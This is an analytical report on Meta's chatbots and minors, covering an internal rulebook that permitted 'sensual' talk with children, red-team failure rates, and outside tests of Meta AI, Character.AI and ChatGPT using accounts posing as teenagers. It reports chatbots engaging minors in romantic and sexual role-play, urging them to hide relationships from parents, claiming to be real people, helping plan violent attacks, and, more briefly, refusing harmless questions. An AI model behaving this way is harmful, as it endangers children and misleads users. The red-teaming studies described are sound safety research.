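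Stone said that adults should not be able to create romantic characters under 18, but the employee went further, writing that adults should not be able to interact with such characters, whoever had made them. If Zuckerberg did give that instruction, Meta had not carried it out 14 months later, when adults could still hold romantic conversations with characters that described themselves as high-school students. The papers do not show whether managers ignored the instruction, Zuckerberg changed his mind, or the employee misunderstood him. Any of these would weaken Stone's defence, because the instruction would not have protected anyone.

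Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, which is the larger difficulty for both sides. The February message and the meeting summary are other people's accounts of his views. The line about parental controls is even less direct, because one employee was telling another what the generative AI leaders had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument.

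Those product leaders may have mattered more than the headlines suggest. Product managers relayed Zuckerberg's complaint after Defcon, and the generative AI leaders turned down parental controls in his name. The Journal also reported that generative AI product leaders were comfortable with their balance between usage and propriety, which frustrated safety staff. They may have taken Zuckerberg's general wish for livelier chatbots further than he intended, or they may have understood him correctly.

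Jurors in New Mexico heard from Zuckerberg in a recorded deposition, but the passage quoted by the San Mateo Daily Journal is about Instagram filters that changed people's appearance. He said that he cared a lot about not cracking down on how people express themselves, and that there had always been pressure to "censor our services". His wording closely resembles that of the February summary, which makes the summary more believable, though he was talking about a different product. The chatbot section of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) contains no finding on who set Meta's policy.

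Reuters reported in its headline that Zuckerberg had blocked "curbs", but the quoted messages show him rejecting only one specific curb, parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* matches the documents more closely because it reports both that he rejected the controls and that he opposed explicit conversations with minors.

Those two positions can be reconciled, because limiting what a chatbot says is different from limiting who may use it. Zuckerberg reportedly accepted limits on explicit talk and childlike romantic characters, but resisted measures that would have kept teenagers away from the chatbots or let their parents do so. This interpretation is an inference from a handful of second-hand reports, but it accounts for most of them.

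If this is right, the preference had a serious drawback because it left Meta dependent on training and filters, which failed with registered 13-year-olds. A simple account limit would have kept those users out.

### The decision of late 2024

In the autumn of 2024, Zuckerberg was still impatient with the limits. According to employees familiar with his remarks, he scolded managers for being slow to make the chatbots more humanlike. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this", he said. He asked why the chatbots could not draw on a user's profile in conversation, why they could not send the first message or join a video call as a friend would, and why their conversations needed such strict limits.

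The remark gives the clearest motive for the looser rules. Zuckerberg saw companion chatbots as the next big change in social media and did not want Meta to be late again. At a town hall in January 2025, he similarly urged staff not to repeat the mistake of dismissing TikTok's short videos as not social enough. Neither remark suggests that he wanted chatbots to have sexual conversations with children. But pressure to move fast and drop restrictions makes it harder for anyone to argue for a new one.

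Some employees thought Meta knew too little to offer such chatbots to teenagers at all. One wrote that the mental health effects of bonding with fictional chatbots were still largely unknown, and that Meta "should not be testing these capabilities on youth". The Journal quoted the note without giving its author or date.

Safety staff knew that they could not remove romantic conversation entirely because Zuckerberg wanted it. According to people familiar with the discussions, they instead lobbied Meta to stop characters from posing as minors and to cut off underage users from any chatbot capable of sexual role-play. The first request is odd if Zuckerberg had already ruled out adult romances with characters under 18 in February. Either staff wanted a broader ban on all characters that posed as minors, or his earlier view had made little difference in practice. The Journal does not say when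 the lobbying began.

The same people said Zuckerberg was reluctant to add limits for teenagers and at first vetoed a proposal to open companion chatbots only to older teens. Staff then brought in more senior executives. The Journal did not name them, so it is unclear whether they included Clegg. Late in 2024, Zuckerberg approved barring registered teen accounts from characters made by users. The Journal cited both employees and documents from the time for this decision, so it is the best supported of the newspaper's claims about what he decided.

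Unlike the proposal he had vetoed, the new rule also applied to older teenagers. But it covered fewer chatbots than staff had asked for, leaving out Meta AI, which failed the Journal's tests with young teenagers' accounts a few weeks later. The rule also did not address adults who talked to childlike characters.

A Meta spokesman denied to the Journal that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. Zuckerberg did agree to keep teenagers away from user-made characters, though the Journal reports that he did so only after a long campaign by his own staff, more than a year after Defcon. The February message, which became public only later, also gives the denial some support. The exchange about parental controls contradicts the denial, unless the generative AI leaders misrepresented Zuckerberg's decision.

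## The internal rulebook that allowed "sensual" talk with children

On 14 August 2025, nearly four months after the Journal's article, Reuters reported that Meta had written rules allowing its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The rules were part of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages. It defines which replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the AI characters. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

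Horwitz, by then at Reuters, wrote both articles the agency published that day. Global News reprinted the main one as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The other, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025), is about the New Jersey man who died after setting out to meet a chatbot. Both are part of the work that won Horwitz and a colleague a Pulitzer Prize, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

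The standards cover much more than conversations with children, including racist arguments, false medical claims and violent pictures. They usually permit material up to a threshold. If a user asked for a picture of "kids fighting", for example, Meta AI could show a boy punching a girl in the face but not one girl impaling another. The rules on romance with children also set a threshold.

### Where the rules drew the line

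Reuters quoted two permissions that concern children. Jackson sets them beside the matching limits.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a child | Conversations that are "romantic or sensual" | Describing "sexual actions to a child when roleplaying" |
| Description of a child | Terms that show the child is attractive | For a child under 13, terms that indicate the child is sexually desirable |

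The rulebook included sample replies for what it permitted. According to Zafar, the sample for romantic conversation is a reply to a high-school student in which the chatbot leads the student to a bed, describes an embrace and kisses, and promises to love the student forever. The sample for describing a child is a reply to an eight-year-old who has mentioned being shirtless, and it praises the child's body in the language of a love poem.

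The first sample stops just before a sexual act but strongly implies that one follows. So the rules distinguished between describing sex and implying it, and a reply that only implied it would probably have passed. None of the published excerpts defines "sensual", which left individual reviewers wide discretion.

The high-school sample also shows that "child" included teenagers, so the ban on describing sexual acts protected a 15-year-old as well as an eight-year-old. However, the limit on describing someone as sexually desirable mentions only children under 13. No published rule stopped a chatbot from describing a 15-year-old that way, as long as it did not describe a sexual act. Another passage of the document might have prohibited this, but then there would have been little reason to write a separate limit for younger children.

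The rules mention eight-year-olds, even though Meta does not let children under 13 use its platforms. Markey (2025), the senator who had questioned Meta about chatbots two years earlier, pointed this out in a new letter. Young children do get onto the platforms and sometimes mention their age, so Meta could have had a sensible reason to cover them. But the sample reply compliments the child, when the natural instruction would be to end the conversation and flag the account.

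Jackson adds that a whole section of the rulebook dealt with users who describe themselves as children. The Journal had found that Meta AI recognized a user's stated age and continued the romantic role-play. The rules allowed this until the chatbot described a sexual act.

### How a written example becomes behaviour

Some of the people who apply the standards in training are contractors. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta hired reviewers through Alignerr and Outlier, which supply people to help train AI. Reviewers told Business Insider that users often talked to Meta's AI as if to a friend or romantic partner, so the reviewers would regularly have needed rules for such conversations.

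Suppose a user who says she is 14 asks a chatbot to play her boyfriend, and a reviewer sees three possible replies. One declines and suggests a different story, one describes a kiss, and one describes a sexual act. Under the standards, the reviewer has to mark the reply describing the sexual act as unacceptable, but can accept both the refusal and the kiss.

Training also depends on which of the two acceptable replies the reviewer prefers. According to the document, acceptable replies are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a company can permit a reply while training its chatbot to give a better one. If Meta had told reviewers to prefer the refusal, the model would have learned to refuse most of the time, even though the reply with the kiss was acceptable.

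If reviewers instead chose the more engaging reply, as annotators for Meta's AI characters did, they could easily pick the one with the kiss. Training would then make romantic replies to minors more likely. A rule that only permitted flirting would have encouraged it, without anyone at Meta writing that chatbots should flirt with children.

This account combines the standards with what Meta has published about its general training. Meta had not explained how it used this document, and Markey asked how it was used in development and whether red teams had access to it. If they did, a tester who got a chatbot to kiss a 14-year-old would have had no violation to report under the standards.

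The rules also drew the line where stopping is hardest. They allowed a story to reach the bedroom, where a sexual act is a likely continuation, and relied on the model to go no further. A ban on all romance with minors would have applied many messages earlier, when the model could still change the subject easily.

In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison called documents like this some of the best documentation of how such systems "can be expected to behave". They are a better guide to a company's intentions than its advice to parents, but they are less reliable for predicting what a chatbot will do. Meta's own tests found violations of its content policies up to 67 percent of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

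### Meta's explanation

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company should never have allowed such conversations with children. He called the examples and notes "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them. He said Meta's policies prohibited "content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors", but acknowledged that the company had inconsistently enforced its ban on such conversations with minors.

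In a document this long, the sample reply to the eight-year-old may have been an error. Several departments approved the document, but the chief ethicist and other senior staff may not have read that example, and somebody may have added it after the main review. Markey asked how Meta added and approved examples, and Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded records showing who had decided to change the standards and when. At the time, the public did not know who was responsible or when the rules had applied.

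But a careless example does not explain the rest of the document, which also contained a general permission for romantic conversation, a ban that marked where the permission ended, and a separate limit for children under 13. Someone had decided how far a chatbot could go with a child and written it down. The permission also fits the messages from March 2024, in which employees discussed romance chatbots for users under 18.

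Meta's response to the Journal makes the explanation harder to accept, because its new version of Meta AI for registered teenagers still allowed kissing. If Meta's policies had prohibited romance with minors in the spring of 2025, that version should have refused kissing too. Its limit was roughly the same as the rulebook's, or somewhat stricter, which suggests that Meta was trying to enforce its existing limit more strictly and had not yet decided to change it.

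Stone's description of the policies is also consistent with the rules he disowned. A company that treats romance and sex as separate can ban "sexualized" role-play and still allow a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old that it loves her. Inconsistent enforcement helps explain why chatbots described sexual acts to minors, but a contractor who approved a kiss was following the document.

The timing also counts against Meta, which kept the permission in its rulebook until August, when Reuters asked about it. The Journal had sent Meta transcripts in February 2025, and members of the U.S. Senate complained to Zuckerberg three days after the article appeared in April. On 27 May, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and colleagues from 27 other states asked Meta whether users under 18 could still engage in romantic role-play with Meta AI, and requested an answer by 10 June.

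Markey slightly overstates the delay in his letter by placing the revision after the agency's article was published. Meta removed the passages in the days before publication, after the agency sent it questions. But Meta had already had more than three months since the Journal's article to check what its standards allowed with minors, and either nobody there checked or someone did and left the passages in place.

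### What replaced the passages

Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document. Stone said the company had not revised some other passages Reuters had flagged, and the rules still allowed romantic role-play with adults. Five days after the report, ten U.S. senators wrote that it was unclear what the revisions contained.

Deleting a permission from the rulebook does not change a model already trained under it. Meta later said it would train its chatbots to avoid flirting with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

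In September, Business Insider obtained newer guidelines for the contractors who train the chatbots. According to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), they ban romantic role-play when the user is a minor, as well as advice to minors about intimacy. This removes most of the uncertainty about where "sensual" ends and sexual begins, because reviewers no longer have to decide how suggestive a scene with a teenager has become.

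The newer rules also forbid romantic role-play when a user asks the chatbot to play a minor. This addresses adults who seek out childlike characters, but it is unclear from the summary whether the rules also cover a character that presents itself as a high-school student without the user asking it to.

### Which of the Journal's findings broke the rules

The version of the standards that Reuters saw has no published date, so it may differ from the one in force when the Journal ran its tests between January and April 2025. The following division of the newspaper's findings assumes that the rules on minors were the same.

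| The Journal's finding | Position under the published rules |
|---|---|
| Meta AI described sexual acts to accounts registered to 13-year-olds | Broke the ban on describing sexual actions to a child |
| Meta AI did the same with users who only stated that they were minors | Broke the same ban |
| Meta AI moved from a romantic scene to kissing with a minor | Allowed |
| Meta AI, in Kristen Bell's voice, spoke of love to a 12-year-old | Allowed, because the published reply was romantic and not sexual |
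| Meta AI commented on a teenager's developing body | Probably allowed, because the limit on sexual descriptions covered only children under 13 |
| Meta AI planned how to hide a meeting from a teenager's parents | No published rule |
| Characters posing as minors took part in romance with adults | No published rule, though Stone said Meta's policies banned sexualised role-play between adults and minors |
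| Popular characters took part in sexual scenarios with adults | Allowed under the exemption for romantic role-play |
| A character suggested meeting at a real café | Allowed |

The most serious finding, explicit role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, broke Meta's rules. The rulebook therefore does not support the claim that Meta had approved sex scenes with children. It is also consistent with the note quoted by the Journal, in which an employee treated inappropriate replies to minors as violations. Meta's training and filters failed to prevent the explicit scenes.

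The rules allowed much of what led up to the explicit scenes. In the conversation in the voice of the wrestler John Cena, no published rule clearly banned the chatbot from telling a 14-year-old that it wanted her, because she was over 12. Only the sexual scene that followed broke the rules. Better enforcement would have ended the conversation sooner, but it would still have allowed the chatbot to court a 14-year-old in an adult's voice.

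The reply in Bell's voice more clearly shows a fault in the rules. A reviewer applying the standards could have passed it, even though Information Age quoted it as an example of what had gone wrong and most parents would probably agree.

The café invitation also complied with the rules. Horwitz found no restriction in the document on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet in person. Four months after the New Jersey man's death, a Reuters reporter tried several of Meta's characters, including the one that had invited him. They often suggested meeting without prompting and told the reporter they were real.

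## Later tests by Meta, by outside groups and on rival chatbots

The Journal published no failure rate for Meta's chatbots. In an internal document dated 6 June 2025, six weeks after the Journal's article, Meta recorded how often one of its chatbot products broke the company's content policies during red teaming. The document became public in February 2026 at the New Mexico trial, which Meta lost.

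### Meta's red-team results

The product failed 66.8 percent of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 percent of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8 percent of those on suicide and self-harm.

Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, discussed the results in court as an expert witness for the state. He was already a critic of Meta's products. According to NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), he had written a study of Instagram with Arturo Béjar, a former Meta executive who also testified, and the study was cited at the trial.

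Meta and McCoy disagree about what the red team tested. McCoy spoke of outcomes "when it was deployed", which suggests people were using it, but Meta says it never launched the product. News coverage reflects both versions. NYU Tandon attributes the failures to Meta's "AI chatbots", while Axios' headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), follows Meta's account.

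If the product was live, Meta was offering the public a system that it knew failed about two thirds of its hardest child-safety tests. If Meta never launched it, the red team did its job and the company sensibly kept a bad product off the market. Meta's account is plausible, because companies normally do this kind of testing before launch.

Even so, Meta's account doesn't rule out similar problems in the chatbots already in its apps. Meta AI and the AI characters run on the same technology, and a new product could easily have shared their model or filters. But the new product could also have been an early version tested before Meta added any filters, in which case the live chatbots might have done much better. Results from the same tests on Meta AI in June 2025 would show whether it did better, but none are public.

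The 66.8 percent failure rate also isn't specific to the kind of role-play the Journal found. "Child sexual exploitation" is a broad label that could cover an adult asking for sexual stories about children as well as a 13-year-old in a role-play. The public figures don't include the prompts or their number, so it is unclear how many tests involved a user who was a minor.

The number of failures also depends on which rules the testers applied. Meta's rulebook still allowed romance with children in June 2025, so if the testers used it, most parents would have counted more failures than Meta did.

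On the other hand, red teams choose difficult prompts on purpose. The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child abuse, warns in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that more harmful outputs do not always mean a more dangerous system, since the company may have expanded its testing. That is a fair warning about raw counts. Running more tests does not in itself raise the percentage of harmful outputs, but using harder prompts does.

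### What the rate would mean in ordinary use

The failure rate on test prompts doesn't measure how often a product would break the rules in ordinary use, which also depends on how common such prompts are. Suppose that teenagers held 10 million chats with a product like this one, and that 1 in 10,000 of those chats resembled the red team's prompts on child sexual exploitation. At a failure rate of 66.8 percent, the product would break the rules in 668 of those 1,000 chats, or about one in 15,000 of all chats.

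Only the failure rate in this example is real. The same rate would produce 66,800 failures if 1 chat in 100 resembled the prompts, but about seven if 1 in a million did. The red-team document is therefore of very little use for estimating how many teenagers received such replies.

The example also assumes that the chatbot would fail as often in teenagers' chats as it did on the red team's prompts. A teenager who came to the subject by accident would probably write something milder than a trained tester, which should lower the rate. But one who kept trying all evening would have many more chances to get a failure than a single test prompt gives.

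In April 2025, Meta said in its defence that conversations like the Journal's were extremely rare. That claim is about the 1 in 10,000 figure, and the red-team result does not contradict it. But Meta can lower the failure rate or keep teenagers out of the product, even though it has little control over how often they bring up sex.

### Common Sense Media's assessment

Outside groups tested the chatbots that were available to teenagers. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that rates apps, films and other media for families, ran the broadest of these tests. It published its assessment of Meta AI on 28 August, four months after the Journal's article and two weeks after Reuters revealed the rulebook.

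The testers used accounts set to teenage ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. They talked to the assistant and the AI characters and followed the organisation's standard plan for sensitive subjects, including self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, hate speech and sex. They rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk and recommended that nobody under 18 use it.

Common Sense Media's finding on sexual role-play was more favourable to Meta than the rating suggests. According to the full assessment, Meta AI had become "much better at identifying and filtering sexual content for teen accounts" since Meta's fixes, although it did not always block explicit role-play. The group was otherwise scathing about Meta, so this finding is good evidence that the changes for registered teenagers had an effect.

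The content that still got through tended to lack explicit words. In one test, Meta AI failed to react to a description of a teacher grooming a student, when it should have urged the user to tell a trusted adult. The organisation advised Meta to replace keyword filters with ones that account for context. Meta has described its filters as trained classifiers, which can in principle do more than match words, but a classifier trained mainly on explicit text will have much the same weakness.

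The chatbots also joined in detailed role-play about taking drugs, which sometimes turned sexual. Occasionally a character made the first advance by inviting the user to its home while its parents were out. Characters also sent the teen accounts sexualised pictures of themselves.

Meta itself had made one of the characters that sent such pictures, "Older bro Zach". In late 2024 the company had barred registered teen accounts from user-made characters, but not from its own. Teenagers could also still talk to "Big sis Billie", the persona that had invited the New Jersey man to New York. Common Sense Media wrote that user-made characters were available to teenagers as well. Either Meta's rule had gaps, or the organisation was describing the product in general rather than what its teen accounts could open.

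Several characters insisted that they were real people. One told a tester that it had seen her in the school hallway and thought she was pretty. A teenager who half believes that a character is real may find it much harder to dismiss a romantic approach as a game.

Most of the assessment, and most of the reason for the rating, concerned subjects other than sex. Meta AI gave no crisis resources to some test accounts that disclosed self-harm, and it went along with plans for suicide and for bullying classmates. It also refused some harmless questions about friendship and growing up. The feature that stores facts about each user recorded one tester's weight loss in detail but left out that she loved her sister and liked history. The chatbot brought up her weight again in later chats.

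The assessment has the same weakness as the Journal's article, because Common Sense Media gave neither the number of conversations nor a failure rate. It relies heavily on words like "regularly" and on examples that testers managed to elicit. The organisation was also campaigning against the product and started a petition with the report. However, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, notes that Washington Post reporters also tested the chatbot and found that it gave teen accounts guidance on suicide, drugs and bullying.

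### Tests of Meta AI since the summer of 2025

No outside group appears to have published a study in 2026 that repeated the Journal's tests of sexual role-play on accounts registered to teenagers and counted the results. Researchers have continued to test Meta AI with teen accounts, but for other dangers.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab reported on four assistants: Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Experts using teen accounts posed as users in mental distress and sent them thousands of messages. Harrison Dupré recounts in *Fundamentally Unsafe* that all four fell short and did much worse in long conversations than in short ones. Role-play usually takes many messages, so the same decline could affect it, although the experts did not test that.

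The most precise figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and advocacy group working with CNN. In November and December 2025, its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. They used 18 scenarios and two accounts, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 replies, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The group published the results on 11 March 2026.

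Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta AI gave practical help in 97 percent of its replies. If the replies were spread evenly, each chatbot gave about 70, so Meta AI withheld help only two or three times. Perplexity, an AI search engine, helped every time. The average for all ten chatbots was roughly 75 percent. According to ASIS International, only Claude and Snapchat's My AI declined more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of its replies.

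Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. The 97 percent figure doesn't show how Meta AI handled sexual conversation by then, because a company can train a model well on one subject and badly on another. Meta had good reason to work on sexual conversation first, after a year of bad publicity about sex and minors.

Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website on children's online safety, cited Claude's refusals as proof that effective guardrails are technically possible. Meta AI, tested with accounts posing as 13-year-olds, failed on requests that at least one rival mostly refused.

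### Character.AI and accounts posing as children

In the summer of 2025, two US campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, ran the fullest test of sexual role-play on a rival service. They tested Character.AI, a start-up's app on which users build and share characters, much as users did in AI Studio. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes the method in far more detail than the Journal gave for its own tests.

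Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened a Character.AI account for each. They registered each account under the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which they registered as 13 because the service accepted nobody younger. They also stated the child's age within the first five minutes of every conversation.

For each child, the researchers picked ten characters that might appeal to someone with those interests. Every character had at least 5,000 earlier interactions with users. After talking to each character for 15 minutes, the researchers dropped those that merely repeated or answered what the user wrote. They held longer conversations with the remaining 26.

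In about 50 hours, they counted 669 harmful replies. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 replies ranging from flirting and kissing to simulated sexual acts. All of these replies came from characters with adult personas, including a 34-year-old art teacher who confessed romantic feelings to the 12-year-old. Several characters told the child to hide the relationship from their parents, as Meta AI had done in the Journal's tests.

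The researchers published full transcripts, so anyone can check how they judged a reply. They did not report the characters' total number of replies, so the count of 296 can't be turned into a failure rate. A single bad conversation can add dozens of replies to that count. Dropping the duller characters probably also increased it, and in some conversations the testers themselves raised the sensitive subject or encouraged the romance.

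In several conversations, Character.AI's filters blocked a message when the scene was about to become explicit, but the character stayed in its role and the romance continued. One character, supposedly 21, responded to a blocked message by pressing the 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. A filter that removes single messages can block the most explicit text and still leave a child talking to a chatbot playing an adult who wants sex.

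A character presented as a therapist asked the 13-year-old how old she was, and the service's filter blocked her answer. The filter may have been meant to protect children's personal details, but it kept the model from receiving another indication that she was a child.

One character that claimed to be 18 told a 14-year-old that they were a year apart, which suggests that the model was not tracking their ages correctly. Other characters repeated the child's age correctly but said it did not matter. Meta AI had mostly done the same with the Journal's testers.

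The researchers also found characters on Character.AI made to resemble young children. They did not test them but worried that adults could use them to rehearse grooming. Meta's safety staff had raised a similar concern in 2024. Character.AI seems to have checked new characters less than Meta did. A character the researchers created there went live immediately, with no sign of a review.

Common Sense Media had reached a similar view of companion apps. Its *AI Companions Decoded* describes harmful sexual role-play and reports that testers could easily get around age limits and Character.AI's protections for teenagers.

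Character.AI has changed its service since these tests. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce new age checks (Fortune, 2025). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) looks back on two years of reporting on the service and describes its moderation as extraordinarily flawed.

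### Meta's tests of its rivals

Meta almost certainly has better data for comparing chatbots than anyone outside the industry. In June 2026, WIRED revealed that hundreds of contractors had posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI for Meta. The contracting company Covalen ran the project, known internally as Cannes.

The contractors opened accounts with birth dates under 18, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* that one round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts, and that the work was still going on in April 2026. WIRED reviewed a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. At least 239, or about 6 percent, dealt with sex or romance, hundreds with suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more with eating disorders.

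The coverage gives the numbers and subjects of the prompts but no failure rates, so the project doesn't show whether Meta's chatbots did worse than their rivals.

Meta called the project responsible and standard in the industry, and said it had not trained its models on the replies, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. The documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the data. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta also described the work as safety benchmarking. Benchmarking normally means comparing a product with its competitors, so Meta may well have given Meta AI the same prompts. If it did, it could answer the Journal's claim with figures.

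The rival companies had not agreed to the tests. Character.AI said the tests broke its terms of service, OpenAI said it was looking into them, and Google said it had not approved them but could not tell whether they broke its rules.

The project also makes Meta's response to the Journal look weaker. In April 2025 Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as manipulative and hypothetical. By August its own contractors had finished a round of tests in which they also posed as minors and wrote prompts designed to draw out replies the chatbots should refuse to give. Meta was right to call this a normal way to test safety, and that applies to the Journal's tests too.

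### Whether Meta was unusual

The Journal wrote that Meta was unique among its top peers in letting its chatbots offer a full range of social interaction, including romantic role-play. This claim is about what companies permitted, so a test showing that a rival's chatbot also misbehaved with minors would not necessarily contradict it. The rival's rules may have prohibited that behavior.

In 2023 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and found that it frequently had inappropriate conversations about sex and drugs with users who said they were 13 or 15 (Fortune, 2023). These were conversations about sex rather than sexual role-play, and the test relied on the ages users stated. Still, Meta and its competitors had a public warning, months before Meta released its first AI characters, that a chatbot might ignore a teenager's age.

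Character.AI, a start-up that specialised in companions, went further, and its characters behaved with registered minors much as Meta AI had. But the Journal was comparing Meta with the biggest technology companies.

Design partly explains the difference from OpenAI and Google. Fortune noted in 2023 that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, had no character to represent it, unlike Meta's and Snapchat's chatbots. An assistant without a persona can still write a sexual story, but it does not open with a flirtatious message or have a role to maintain.

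Common Sense Media's ratings allow a rough comparison between Meta AI and ChatGPT. In August 2025 it rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers, while its rating of ChatGPT at the time was "moderate risk". According to PBS, the organisation considered ChatGPT safer than chatbots built to play realistic characters or romantic partners, but not safe in every use. Common Sense Media later reported that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled to keep boundaries in long ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios or tried out personas.

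The Journal's claim therefore describes company policy in early 2025 reasonably well, if "top peers" means firms like OpenAI and Google. It would be wrong if taken to mean that only Meta's chatbots had sexual conversations with minors.

### Which results can be compared

The tests differ in what they asked, whom the testers pretended to be and what they counted.

| Test | Chatbots | Subject | Published result |
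|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal, January to April 2025 | Meta AI and AI characters | Sexual role-play | No count |
| Meta's red team, June 2025 | A product that Meta says it never launched | Child sexual exploitation, among others | 66.8% failure rate |
| Common Sense Media, August 2025 | Meta AI and AI characters | Many, including sexual role-play | "Unacceptable" rating, no count |
| ParentsTogether Action, September 2025 | Character.AI | Many, including sexual role-play | 296 sexual or grooming replies in about 50 hours |
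| Meta's contractors, round ending August 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI | Many, including sex and romance | No results |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, late 2025 | Ten chatbots, including Meta AI | Violent attacks | Meta AI helped in 97% of replies |

Only the last test in the table allows a numerical comparison between Meta and its rivals, because the researchers gave all ten chatbots the same scenarios and judged the replies by the same standard, but it does not cover sex. The 66.8 percent and 97 percent figures come from tests with different products, subjects and definitions of failure, so they are not evidence that Meta AI got worse between June and December 2025.

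The Journal tested Meta AI and ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI, both using accounts registered to minors with stated ages. Both found chatbots that romanced a child, described sexual acts and suggested ways to deceive the parents. The results do not show which service did so more often.

Persistent questioning doubled the number of questions to which ChatGPT gave a harmful answer in tests by the Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate). In October 2026, the center used four accounts registered to 13-year-olds to ask ChatGPT 30 questions each about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41 percent. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each question that ChatGPT had answered safely, which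 brought the total to 98 of the 120, or 82 percent.

The product and the questions were the same in both rounds, and the rate doubled because the testers persisted. A company could make itself look better by comparing its own 41 percent with a competitor's 82. OpenAI objected that the researchers do not apply their method consistently across AI products. That is a reasonable complaint about any ranking, but it does not make the harmful answers acceptable.

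Results for a single product also go out of date quickly. In an earlier test by the same group, in August 2025, 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT replies (53 percent) were harmful, according to Education Week (2025). Better Internet for Kids reports that in another comparison by the group, the harmful share rose from 43 to 53 percent after OpenAI released GPT-5, so a newer model is not always safer. OpenAI has since introduced a version for teenagers, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* cautions that a November 2025 evaluation of its parental controls does not show how the current product performs.

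The same caution applies to Meta AI, which Meta has changed several times since the Journal's tests. A useful new test would send the same romantic and sexual opening messages to Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini, with a fixed number of follow-up messages. In 2025, Meta's contractors had the accounts and spreadsheets to do most of this.

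## How many teenagers were exposed, and what is known about harm

Meta called the use that The Wall Street Journal tested "hypothetical". The newspaper's reporting partly contradicts this, because people familiar with the work said companionship was the dominant use of Meta's AI characters. However, the newspaper also wrote that chatbots were "not yet hugely popular" among Meta's three billion users, so the number of people who treated one as a companion may have been modest. It gave no figures for teenagers, and the best substitute is surveys in which teenagers describe what they do.

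### What teenagers report in surveys

Common Sense Media surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, around the time the Journal's article appeared. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, report that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Eight percent, or about 85 of the teenagers, said they used companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions.

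The 72 percent figure may be too high. The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and counted ChatGPT if a teenager used it that way. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with general chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey that autumn, only 9 percent of teenagers had used Character.AI, one of Common Sense Media's two examples of companion apps.

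The 8 percent figure is more relevant to the Journal's findings, but "flirtatious" could mean anything from a joke to a long sexual role-play, and the teenagers did not say which company's chatbot they had used. Nick Clegg had feared that sexual interactions would become teenagers' main use of Meta's companions. Across all companies, at least, more teenagers reported using companions to practise conversation (18 percent) or for emotional support (12 percent) than for flirting.

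Research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, produced a much higher figure for romance, 19 percent. That figure includes students who only know someone who has had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, according to the full headline of WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) cites the research for the claim that 19 percent of adolescents have used chatbots for romantic relationships themselves. If one student dates a chatbot and tells four friends, all five count, so the share who have had such a relationship could be far lower.

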